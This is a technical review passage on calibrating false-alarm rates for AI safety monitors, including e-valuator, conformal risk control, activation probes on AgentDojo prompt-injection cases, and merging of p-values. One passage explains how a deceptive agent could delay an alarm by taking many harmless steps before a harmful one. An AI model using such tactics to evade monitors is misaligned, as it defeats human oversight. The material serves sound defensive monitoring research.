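With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which the sequence above crosses at its fifth step. The operator can set this threshold without a calibration set and without knowing how long the output will be. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) compares three common ways to limit false alarms in a stream. The strictest bounds the probability of a false alarm over the entire stream, as Ville's inequality does. This also bounds the probability up to any fixed time and meets any required minimum for the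 average time to a false alarm.

Of all test martingales, the density ratio has the logarithm that grows fastest on average when the output is wrong, so it tends to reach the threshold early. In the example, M typically grows by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per step in wrong outputs and takes about 13 steps to reach 20. Many wrong outputs of five or six steps would end before M reaches 20.

### Why the estimated ratio needs a calibrated threshold

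Nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with Bayes' rule:

Mₜ = [P(wrong | S₁, ..., Sₜ) / P(correct | S₁, ..., Sₜ)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)].

For each step, e-valuator trains a logistic regression on labelled past outputs to predict from the scores so far whether the output will be wrong. M is the regression's odds that the output will be wrong, multiplied by the ratio of correct to wrong outputs in the same data. If the regression puts the probability of a wrong output at 90% and 60% of the outputs in the data are correct, then M = (0.9/0.1) × (0.6/0.4) = 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

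An estimated ratio may average more than 1 on correct outputs, in which case Ville's inequality no longer applies. Suppose the verifier in the example returns "low" on 30% of steps in correct outputs, but the operator still believes the figure is 20%. The average factor is then 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 0.625 = 1.19. After ten steps, M averages 5.6 on correct outputs, and the threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

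Sadhuka and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold. They fit the ratio on half of the labelled data, and for each correct output in the other half they record the highest value M reaches at any step. This reduces the many checks to one number per output, like Laxhammar and Falkman's running maximum for ship tracks. They then sort these maxima and use the binomial calculation from the previous section to choose one as the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most α. For a stated rate of 5%, they set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires at least 116 correct outputs.

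This guarantee would hold for any statistic computed from the scores so far, including the raw score, and does not rely on martingales. E-value theory only helps in choosing a statistic that is likely to detect wrong outputs quickly.

### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three maths datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They used three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-calling agents after each call, and a process reward model scored the reasoning. These verifiers were weak, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The main experiments used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, over 50 random splits.

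E-valuator's average false-alarm rate stayed within the stated level on all six datasets. A version with Ville's threshold did so only on MedQA and GSM8k. This version used a threshold of 1/α until the last step, then multiplied it by a random number between 0 and 1, which is also valid for an exact martingale. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this version's excess false alarms to errors in the estimated ratio. The table gives the results for HotpotQA at a stated level of 40%.

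| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, cut at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A monitor that flagged outputs at random would have a power equal to its false-alarm rate, so the difference between the two measures what the scores contribute. This difference is 0.47 for e-valuator and 0.24 for the raw score with a calibrated threshold. The raw score also had a much lower false-alarm rate than e-valuator, leaving more of the 40% allowance unused. One likely reason is that language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. Many outputs then tie for the lowest score, and a threshold must flag all of them or none.

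E-valuator also usually stopped wrong outputs sooner. On MATH at a level of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives, though the calibrated raw score was quicker on AIME. The token savings were modest. On MATH, e-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of its tokens, while skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy for the same number of tokens. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

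### One threshold on the raw score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether the density ratio is worth computing. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the raw safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They set λ with conformal risk control (CRC), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. CRC extends conformal prediction from limiting the probability of an error to limiting the average of any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as the threshold moves in one direction.

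Here the loss is 1 if a safe output raises an alarm at any step and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of safe outputs in the calibration set, and let R̂(λ) be the share of them that would raise an alarm at threshold λ. The rule picks the largest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If *a* of the *n* outputs would raise an alarm, the left side equals (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 199 safe outputs and α = 0.05, *a* can be at most 9, so λ is the tenth-lowest of the 199 minimum scores. For this loss, the rule is the same as computing a conformal p-value from each output's minimum score.

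To prove the guarantee, let λ* be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 outputs, including the new one, is at most α. The formula above assigns the new output the worst possible loss of 1, so λ is at most λ*, and the new output's loss at λ is at most its loss at λ*. Since λ* does not depend on the order of the outputs, exchangeability gives each output the same expected loss at λ*, which is at most α.

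Other losses fit the same formula. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone, with a loss of 1 whenever the agent carries out a harmful action on its own. This limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If the agent executes only a tenth of its proposals, a limit of 1% allows up to 10% of the executed actions to be harmful. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the formula to complete agent runs. The steps in a run may depend on one another in any way, because only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

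This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, UCB, whose realised false-alarm rate exceeds α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. UCB computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold λ and picks the largest λ whose bound is at most α.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports a setting with 112 benign calibration streams and a nominal rate of 1%, where the realised false-alarm rate was 3.5%, with an interval of 1.4% to 8.7%. Control on average permits a single calibration set to exceed the nominal rate in this way. If streams are independent and scores are continuous, the Beta distribution from the previous section gives about a one-in-three chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, and about a one-in-five chance that it exceeds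 1.4%, the lower end of that interval. An operator with so few calibration streams should expect such overshoots.

### How the two monitors compare

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of their monitor with two versions of e-valuator, one using the calibrated threshold and the other, "e-valuator-anytime", using 1/α. On the MATH problems, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to label the final answers by comparing them with the reference solutions. All four monitors used step scores from the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

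E-valuator-anytime exceeded its bound on Mistral-7B at the 5% and 10% levels, while the other monitors stayed within theirs throughout. The base rates may explain this. Mistral-7B is right 26% of the time, which makes the second factor in the formula for M 0.35, so M reaches 20 only when the regression estimates the probability of a wrong answer at above 98%. If the true probability is 97%, M should be about 11, so a small error in an extreme probability can cause a false alarm. For Claude Haiku 4.5, M reaches 20 at a probability of only 69%.

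*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 1/α threshold for a monitor learned from data and works out the extra error this causes. The monitor consists of readable rules about events such as repeated failed actions. In the paper's experiment, a step where a rule fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and any other step multiplies it by about 0.77. At α = 0.01 the evidence has to reach 100, which takes 73 steps even if a rule fires at every step.

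On 120 software-repair tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate was therefore 14% at α = 0.01, although 22 runs are too few for a precise estimate. Chen and colleagues' guarantee allows rates above α because it adds a term, which they set at 10%, for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often, and further terms for how much the rules change with the training data. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens and kept 19 of the 22 successes, which is much better than skipping a third of the tasks.

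The calibrated e-valuator and UCB had about equal power on MATH, and the less strict CRC monitor had more power than UCB. The monitors differed most in timing. CRC and UCB flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while both versions of e-valuator took much longer. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite, with the density ratio usually quicker than a threshold on the raw score. The two studies used different verifiers and measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the wrong outputs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. Even so, their results give an operator with a good verifier little reason to start with e-valuator, the more complex method.

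### Honest alarms from weak signals

Running a process reward model on every step requires an extra pass through a second model. Schirmer and colleagues therefore tried a signal that needs no second model, the lowest probability Mistral-7B assigned to any token in each step of its solutions. The monitors still controlled false alarms, but near a 30% false-alarm level, their power was about 0.5 with token probabilities, compared with over 0.9 with the process reward model and 0.3 for random flagging.

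These figures determine how much an alarm should change an operator's mind. Mistral-7B gets 74% of the problems wrong. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, an alarm raises the probability of a wrong answer from 74% to 90% when power is 0.9, but only to 83% when power is 0.5. Calibration makes both monitors' stated false-alarm rates reliable, but it cannot add information that the scores lack.

The same pattern appeared with harmful content. Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. False alarms stayed within the stated levels, but power levelled off below 0.8. On another dataset, FineHarm, they used an existing classifier trained on the same kind of data to detect harm token by token, and power came close to 1.

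Low false-alarm rates can make a poor monitor look good. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested four guard models on 10,075 dialogues and counted an alarm if a model flagged any turn. The guards raised false alarms on 0.2% to 7.6% of the negative dialogues but caught only 5.6% to 62.7% of the positive ones. On one benchmark, BingoGuard-8B flagged 7.6% of the negative dialogues and 5.6% of the attacks, which is worse than chance. That benchmark also counts attacks that the target model refused as positives, so a guard that looks for harmful replies may have had nothing to find in some of them.

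An operator can limit missed detections instead. Schirmer and colleagues apply the same formula to unsafe calibration outputs and pick the smallest λ that keeps the share missed below a target. A weak signal then produces many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator offers no such control, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that one could swap the two hypotheses. The test would then measure the evidence that an output is correct and flag every output without enough of it.

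In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied a guarantee on the error rate of released outputs. To meet a 10% target, a model with a 24% error rate must withhold at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 15.6% of its outputs, however good the score is. If the score carries no information, the only valid rule is to withhold everything, which makes the problem obvious to the operator. Under a false-alarm guarantee, a useless score only leads to missed failures, which nobody notices without labelled examples.

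### From wrong answers to misbehaviour

The false-alarm guarantee still holds when the target is misbehaviour rather than wrong answers, because it depends only on benign outputs being exchangeable. The red-teaming results support this. Most of the other findings are harder to transfer, partly because the data they require is harder to get. An answer key can label thousands of maths solutions with little effort, and both correct and wrong ones are plentiful, whereas someone has to judge whether an agent misbehaved, and real cases are rare. A threshold on the raw score needs only benign examples, but e-valuator also needs examples of misbehaviour to estimate its ratio, and staged examples may score differently from real ones.

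The false-alarm levels are also far too high for a service with many benign sessions. Schirmer and colleagues report levels from 5% upwards, and the clearest differences in both studies appear at 30% or 40%. Stopping a third of good maths solutions may be acceptable if the model can try again, but even at 5%, a service with a million benign sessions could have up to 50,000 false alarms. Neither study reports power at 0.1%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors fell on safe runs. Unsafe runs are usually much rarer in ordinary traffic than in test collections, so at the same false-alarm rate, a larger share of alarms would be false in deployment.

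An attacker or a deceptive agent may try to get past the verifier, unlike a model that makes a mistake in algebra. Because M accumulates evidence over a session, a patient attacker could take many harmless steps before a harmful one to make an alarm less likely. In the low/high example, four low scores in a row are enough to raise an alarm at the start of a session, but after ten high scores M has fallen to 0.009 and it takes nine. E-valuator's regressions could learn to discount old scores, but only if the training data contain such attacks. With a single threshold on the lowest score, earlier high scores do not delay an alarm.

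Timing also matters more for misbehaviour than for wrong answers. A wrong answer does harm when someone uses it, so an alarm at any point before the end is useful. But an agent may delete files partway through its run, and an alarm halfway through may come before or after the deletion. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured when alarms came relative to the start of a failure, using responses that fall into endless repetition. With false alarms allowed on 5% of healthy responses, the first alarm from their activation probes typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started in two of three language models, but usually came afterwards in the third. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, yet the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before the failure as the worst.

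## Activation probes on agents: good ranking, poor alarms

Researchers usually report how well a probe ranks cases, but an operator monitoring an agent needs to know how the probe performs at a single threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao turned probe scores into alarms on four datasets. The probes improved detection on two. On a third, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed an attacker. The fourth had too few benign examples to set a threshold.

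An activation probe turns a language model's hidden states (activations) into one score per input, for example by weighting the last token's activations or by averaging the activations over all tokens and then weighting the result. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the compute. The design they chose averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test data the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

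### Why AUROC says little about alarms

AUROC, the chance that a random bad case outranks a random benign one, is also the monitor's average power over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. If the threshold is set at a random benign case's score, the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that score higher. When scores are continuous, this rate is uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%. The power at that rate is the chance that a bad case scores above the threshold, and averaging this chance over all benign cases gives AUROC.

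AUROC averages a monitor's detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so rates up to 5% make up only a twentieth of it. A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates up to 5% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.95. A second monitor might score half of the bad cases above every benign case and be unable to tell the other half from benign cases. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, yet it would catch more than half of the bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The first monitor catches nothing at that rate, so an operator who needs so few false alarms would pick the wrong monitor by choosing the higher AUROC.

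Privacy researchers met this problem earlier with attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) reported in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that one simple attack was right 60% of the time on balanced data but identified no training examples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They recommended reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

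Safety monitors with equal AUROCs can also differ at low false-alarm rates. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors on reworded harmful and benign prompts for 15 language models. Three monitors had a median AUROC of about 0.81: a linear probe, a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the text, and the safety model Llama Guard 3. The language models themselves refused about 4.5% of the benign prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. With thresholds set to flag the same share of benign prompts, the probe caught 31.5% of harmful prompts, the classifier 34.9% and Llama Guard 3 39.5%. The probe therefore did no better than the refusals at that rate.

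Changing a model can reduce a probe's detection rate at low false-alarm rates more than the change in AUROC suggests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while fine-tuning or compressing the models they monitored. The AUROC of a high-stakes probe fell by a median of 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

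Gao found a case where a probe's ranking got worse while its alarms improved. Training a refusal probe specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more cases (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). This was an exploratory test on results already seen, and a version trained for the 5% setting caught fewer cases than the original.

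### Counting alarms per task

An agent may make many requests to a language model during one task, and some systems retry a task that fails. A reviewer who gets an alarm has to look at the task, whether one step scored high or several. A 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes about 40% per task over ten independent attempts. Gao therefore chose an alarm unit for each dataset before setting thresholds. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, the unit was a case that the agent attempted ten times.

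For each case, the calibration records the highest score among the attempts that turned out safe. A false alarm occurs when this score exceeds the threshold, and a detection occurs when the highest score among the unsafe attempts does. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts therefore counts once as benign and once as positive. For example, if eight attempts are safe, with scores up to 0.60, and two are unsafe, with scores up to 0.70, a threshold of 0.65 gives a detection and no false alarm, while 0.55 gives both.

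Gao sorted the benign maxima and chose the lowest one that kept the false-alarm rate within its target with 95% confidence, using the same binomial calculation that a single threshold requires in Bates and colleagues' setting. With 100 benign AgentDojo cases, this meant the second-highest maximum for a 5% target and the fifth-highest for 10%. These thresholds are stricter than their targets suggest. When calibration and test cases come from the same source, using the second-highest of 100 benign scores gives an average false-alarm rate of 2/101, or about 2%. This safety margin causes some of the missed detections at the 5% setting.

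### Results on four datasets

The four datasets ask different questions:

- Models Under Pressure, from McKenzie and colleagues' work, asks whether an input is high-stakes.
- The LASR dataset asks whether Llama-3.2-3B is about to refuse a request.
- AgentDojo asks whether an agent will carry out a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in data returned by a tool.
- ST-WebAgentBench asks whether a browser agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

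In the table, the "text" monitor uses only information visible in the input, the "probe" monitor uses activations, and the "combined" monitor uses both. FA is the false-alarm rate on test data. The AUROCs compare whole alarm units, except the one for the averaged AgentDojo probe.

| Dataset | Monitor | AUROC | FA, 5% setting | Detected | FA, 10% setting | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
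| | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
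| | Probe, averaged | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| | Probe | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| | Combined | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

At the 5% setting, adding the probe to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR. At the 10% setting, the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain was uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that did not, the gain at the 5% setting was 8 points rather than 11.

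No monitor met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both settings. That figure was Gao's own choice, and a monitor that catches 64% of cases with under 1% false alarms could still be useful. However, high-stakes questions and refusals are not misbehaviour. The gain on Models Under Pressure is also relative to a simple word-based text monitor. A probe's input is computed entirely from the text the model has read, so a capable enough text monitor could in principle match the probe given the same text. The probe's advantage is that it extracts useful information with little compute.

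### What went wrong on AgentDojo

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, much smaller than the models companies usually deploy as agents. The monitor read the agent's activations at the first request after a tool returned the attacker's text, before the agent chose its next action. Of the 82 test cases that reached this point, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

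The AUROC of 0.92 comes from a secondary probe that averaged activations over the whole request, and it was calculated on single attempts rather than whole cases. At the 5% setting, this probe caught none of the 38 positive cases. A few high-scoring benign cases in the calibration set can cause this, because they set the threshold. The main probe, which read only the last token, caught two of the 38.

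At the 10% setting, the main probe caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. The text and combined monitors each raised 15 false alarms, or 20.0%. If calibration and test cases had been independent draws from the same source, the main probe would have averaged about four false alarms, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases differed. Dependence between cases could also contribute, since AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacks, and cases that share a task may score alike. The 100 benign cases would then contain less information than the calculation assumes.

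The timing of the check may explain some of the missed detections. The agent's choices were partly random, so two attempts with the same history could end differently despite having the same activations and the same score at the moment of the check. If this were true of all 31 mixed cases, every detection in a mixed case would come with a false alarm. A monitor allowed three false alarms in 75 cases could then catch at most three mixed cases and the seven cases with no safe attempts, or 10 of 38. Checking again after the agent proposes an action would give the monitor information it lacked here.

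The ten attempts were a stress test and did not represent ordinary use. Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case and new thresholds. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases and the combined monitor caught 2. At the 10% setting, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 8.8% and the combined monitor's was 11.8%. Both are close to the target, but they come from only 34 benign cases. Depending on which of the ten attempts was used, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%.

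These numbers are too unstable to predict how a probe would perform on another agent. The test had 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, and the benchmark covered one kind of attack in four groups of tasks. All the detections at the 5% setting came from one group, simulated work in the chat program Slack. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also occurred in Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% there, compared with 2.7% overall.

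### Matching the remedy to the cause

Gao distinguishes three reasons why a probe may fail as an alarm: too few benign units, scores that do not separate the cases, and calibration data unlike the deployment. Each reason needs a different remedy, and an operator can waste a lot of effort on the wrong one.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, each a template for a type of task. Even a 10% false-alarm target requires 29 units for 95% confidence, so the rule set an infinite threshold and could never raise an alarm. Gao did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. More recorded steps from the same templates would not have helped, because only separate templates counted as independent units. The test set contained 2,237 scored browser actions but only 28 benign templates.

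The remedy is to collect new kinds of benign tasks or accept less certainty. If the threshold were the highest of 23 benign scores, the average false-alarm rate would be about 4%, but there would be a 9% chance that the true rate exceeded 10%, and Gao's rule allows only a 5% chance. For chatbots, by contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrated probes to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations.

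If false alarms stay within the target but the monitor misses many bad cases because its scores do not separate them from normal ones, more calibration data can recover only the detections lost to the safety margin. On LASR, removing the margin at the 5% setting would have raised the probe's detection rate from 71.9% to 74.8%. Detecting more than that requires a better score. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use to the training data.

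A second monitor can also examine cases where the probe's score is uncertain. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, sent about 8% of inputs to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. An operator who does this has to calibrate the two monitors' final decision, because the probe's threshold alone no longer determines the false-alarm rate. The second monitor cannot catch bad cases that the probe confidently passes as benign.

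A score can separate the test cases for the wrong reason. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to tell ordinary webpage screenshots from screenshots with a malicious banner. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, but it also reacted to gibberish banners of the same size, and on 20 test runs it could not reliably tell the two kinds of banner apart. Such a probe needs harmless banners in its training data. Adding them only to the calibration set would raise the threshold, and the probe would miss real attacks.

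When the calibration data differ from the deployment data, the false-alarm rate on new benign cases is well above the target, as on AgentDojo at the 10% setting. Adding more of the same calibration data only makes the threshold more precise for the wrong population. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold on harmless prompts containing alarming words, and the probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The calibration set has to include the kinds of benign traffic the monitor will receive, in roughly the same proportions.

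Calibration on each run's highest score can work when tasks recur. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it for a text-based monitor that predicts agent failures on four benchmarks. The monitor was calibrated on 136 to 1,111 successful runs, and every test task had also appeared in training. With a 10% target, average false-alarm rates on the test runs were between 7% and 13%. AgentDojo's calibration and test sets had no user tasks in common, which is a harder test and closer to the situation of an operator whose users keep bringing new tasks.

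When the model changes, the probe may need repair before recalibration. Duan found that compression rarely harmed probes but fine-tuning often did. After the most common kind of fine-tuning, 43% of probe tests lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. Realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases on which Duan tried it, without new labels. The operator still needs fresh benign scores to check the threshold, because a restored AUROC does not guarantee the old false-alarm rate.

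## Merging p-values from many layers: the Polysemantic Dropout detector

A language model has dozens of layers, and a detector can take a score from several of them. The operator then has several p-values for the same input and must merge them into one alarm decision. There are many merging rules, and their results can differ widely. If three layers give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, one common rule merges them into 0.006 and another into 0.23.

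*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur et al., 2025) merges p-values from three layers to detect inputs from outside a specialised model's field. These models can answer badly outside their field. MentaLLaMA, a mental health model, tended to connect unrelated questions to mental health, and EYE-LLaMA, an ophthalmology model, mostly made up its answers. An out-of-field input is not misbehaviour, but the same merging problem arises whenever several monitors score one session.

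### The dropout score

The detector measures how many neurons it can switch off in a layer before the model's answer changes. Gupta and colleagues expected a specialised model to store knowledge of its own field redundantly, spread over many neurons, so that its answers there would survive more damage. ("Polysemantic" neurons are ones that respond to several unrelated concepts.)

For each layer, the detector lists the 30 neurons most active at the last token of the answer. It switches off five of them, has the model answer again, and asks GPT-4o whether the two answers mean the same. If they do, it switches off ten, then fifteen, and so on until the meaning changes. The dropout tolerance is the share of the layer's neurons that are off at that point, and the suspicion score is 1 minus this share. The detector then converts each layer's score into an ordinary conformal p-value using a calibration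 set of in-domain questions. With three layers (7, 15 and 22, from the early, middle and late parts of the model), one input can require up to 18 extra answers.

Switching neurons off five at a time gives each layer at most six different scores, so many inputs tie. In a test on EyeQA, EYE-LLaMA's in-domain dataset, 59% of answers had changed by the time ten neurons in layer 15 were off. A question whose answer changes at the tenth neuron gets a p-value of about 0.59 or more, and only answers that change with the first five neurons can get a lower one. Ties can make strict alarm thresholds unusable, though the guarantee still holds.

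Some answers never change at a given layer, which leaves that layer's score undefined. On the EyeQA calibration set, 91% of answers changed at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. The detector skips layers without a score. If no layer has a score, it treats the input as in-domain, which happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's queries.

### Results on two medical models

Both models are built on LLaMA 2. The in-domain data were EyeQA for EYE-LLaMA and IMHI, a collection of mental-health tasks based on social media posts, for MentaLLaMA. The foreign inputs came from COVID-QA, which has 2,019 expert-written questions and answers about COVID-19, and MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Gupta and colleagues removed the ophthalmology questions from MedMCQA before testing EYE-LLaMA. The table gives the AUROC.

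| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 alone | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Layer 15 alone | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Layer 22 alone | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Merged, Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Merged, harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Merged, geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
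| Merged, arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Merging p-values by their arithmetic mean beat the best single layer by 2 to 8 points. But on EYE-LLaMA, the Bonferroni rule, which uses only the smallest p-value, did worse than layer 7 alone.

Gupta and colleagues report gains of up to 37 points over raw scores. At layer 7, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73, while the p-value computed from it had 0.77 to 0.94. Turning a score into a p-value preserves the order of the inputs apart from ties, so it should hardly change the AUROC. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the treatment of answers that never changed. The comparison with single-layer p-values better measures what merging contributes.

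The detector may also have partly recognised the format of the questions rather than their subject. MedMCQA is entirely multiple-choice, and on EyeQA, 41% of the questions whose answers changed within ten neurons were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that changed only when the limit rose from 30 to 50.

### Dependent p-values and Fisher's method

The p-values from the three layers are dependent. Layer 22 builds on layer 15, which builds on layer 7, so an oddly worded in-domain question may look fragile at all three. The layers also share calibration questions. If these happen to be unusually robust, all three p-values will tend to be too small for every new input.

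Fisher's method, the classic way to merge p-values, requires independence. It multiplies the p-values and computes how often independent uniform numbers would have a product that small. For three p-values with product P, the answer is

P × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln P.

In the example, P = 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.00012 and L = 9.03, which gives 0.006.

If the three layers instead always gave identical p-values, Fisher's method at a 5% level would raise an alarm whenever the shared p-value was at most 0.123, giving a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. At a 1% level the rate would be 6.1%, and at 0.1% it would be 2.4%, or 24 times the stated rate. The relative error is largest at strict levels, which an operator needs when misbehaviour is rare.

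### Counting small p-values

The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K, the number of p-values, which in the example gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. This is equivalent to running each of the K checks at α/K, so the rule is valid under any dependence between the p-values. It is stricter than necessary when the detectors nearly duplicate one another. With three identical p-values, the real false-alarm rate is only α/3.

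Voting rules can have the same guarantee. On a benign input, the expected number of layers with a p-value at or below t is at most Kt, so the chance that k or more layers have such a p-value is at most Kt/k. The k-th smallest p-value times K/k is therefore a valid p-value, however the layers' p-values depend on each other. Vovk and Wang (2012) credit this result to Rüger in *Combining p-values via averaging*. For two layers out of three, the combined p-value in the example is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. Gupta and colleagues tested majority voting as a baseline and wrote that it has no false-alarm guarantee. It would have one if each of the three layers voted at level 2α/3 instead of α.

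Choosing k after seeing the p-values requires more care. The Simes rule computes K/k times the k-th smallest p-value for every k and takes the lowest result, here 0.03. It is valid for independent p-values and under many kinds of positive dependence. Hommel's version allows any dependence by multiplying the result by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, which gives 0.055. Bates and colleagues prove positive dependence for many items scored by one detector, so their proof does not justify using the Simes rule for one item scored by many detectors.

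### Averaging e-values

Merging is much simpler for e-values, whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. An operator can therefore raise an alarm when the average reaches 1/α, as with a single e-value. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) sets out this rule. According to *E-values* (2019), the plain average is essentially the best way to merge e-values if all are treated alike.

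Multiplying e-values gives stronger evidence, but they must be independent or successive factors of a test martingale, as in e-valuator. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that under arbitrary dependence, e-values are trivial to merge and p-values are hard to merge, while the reverse holds under independence.

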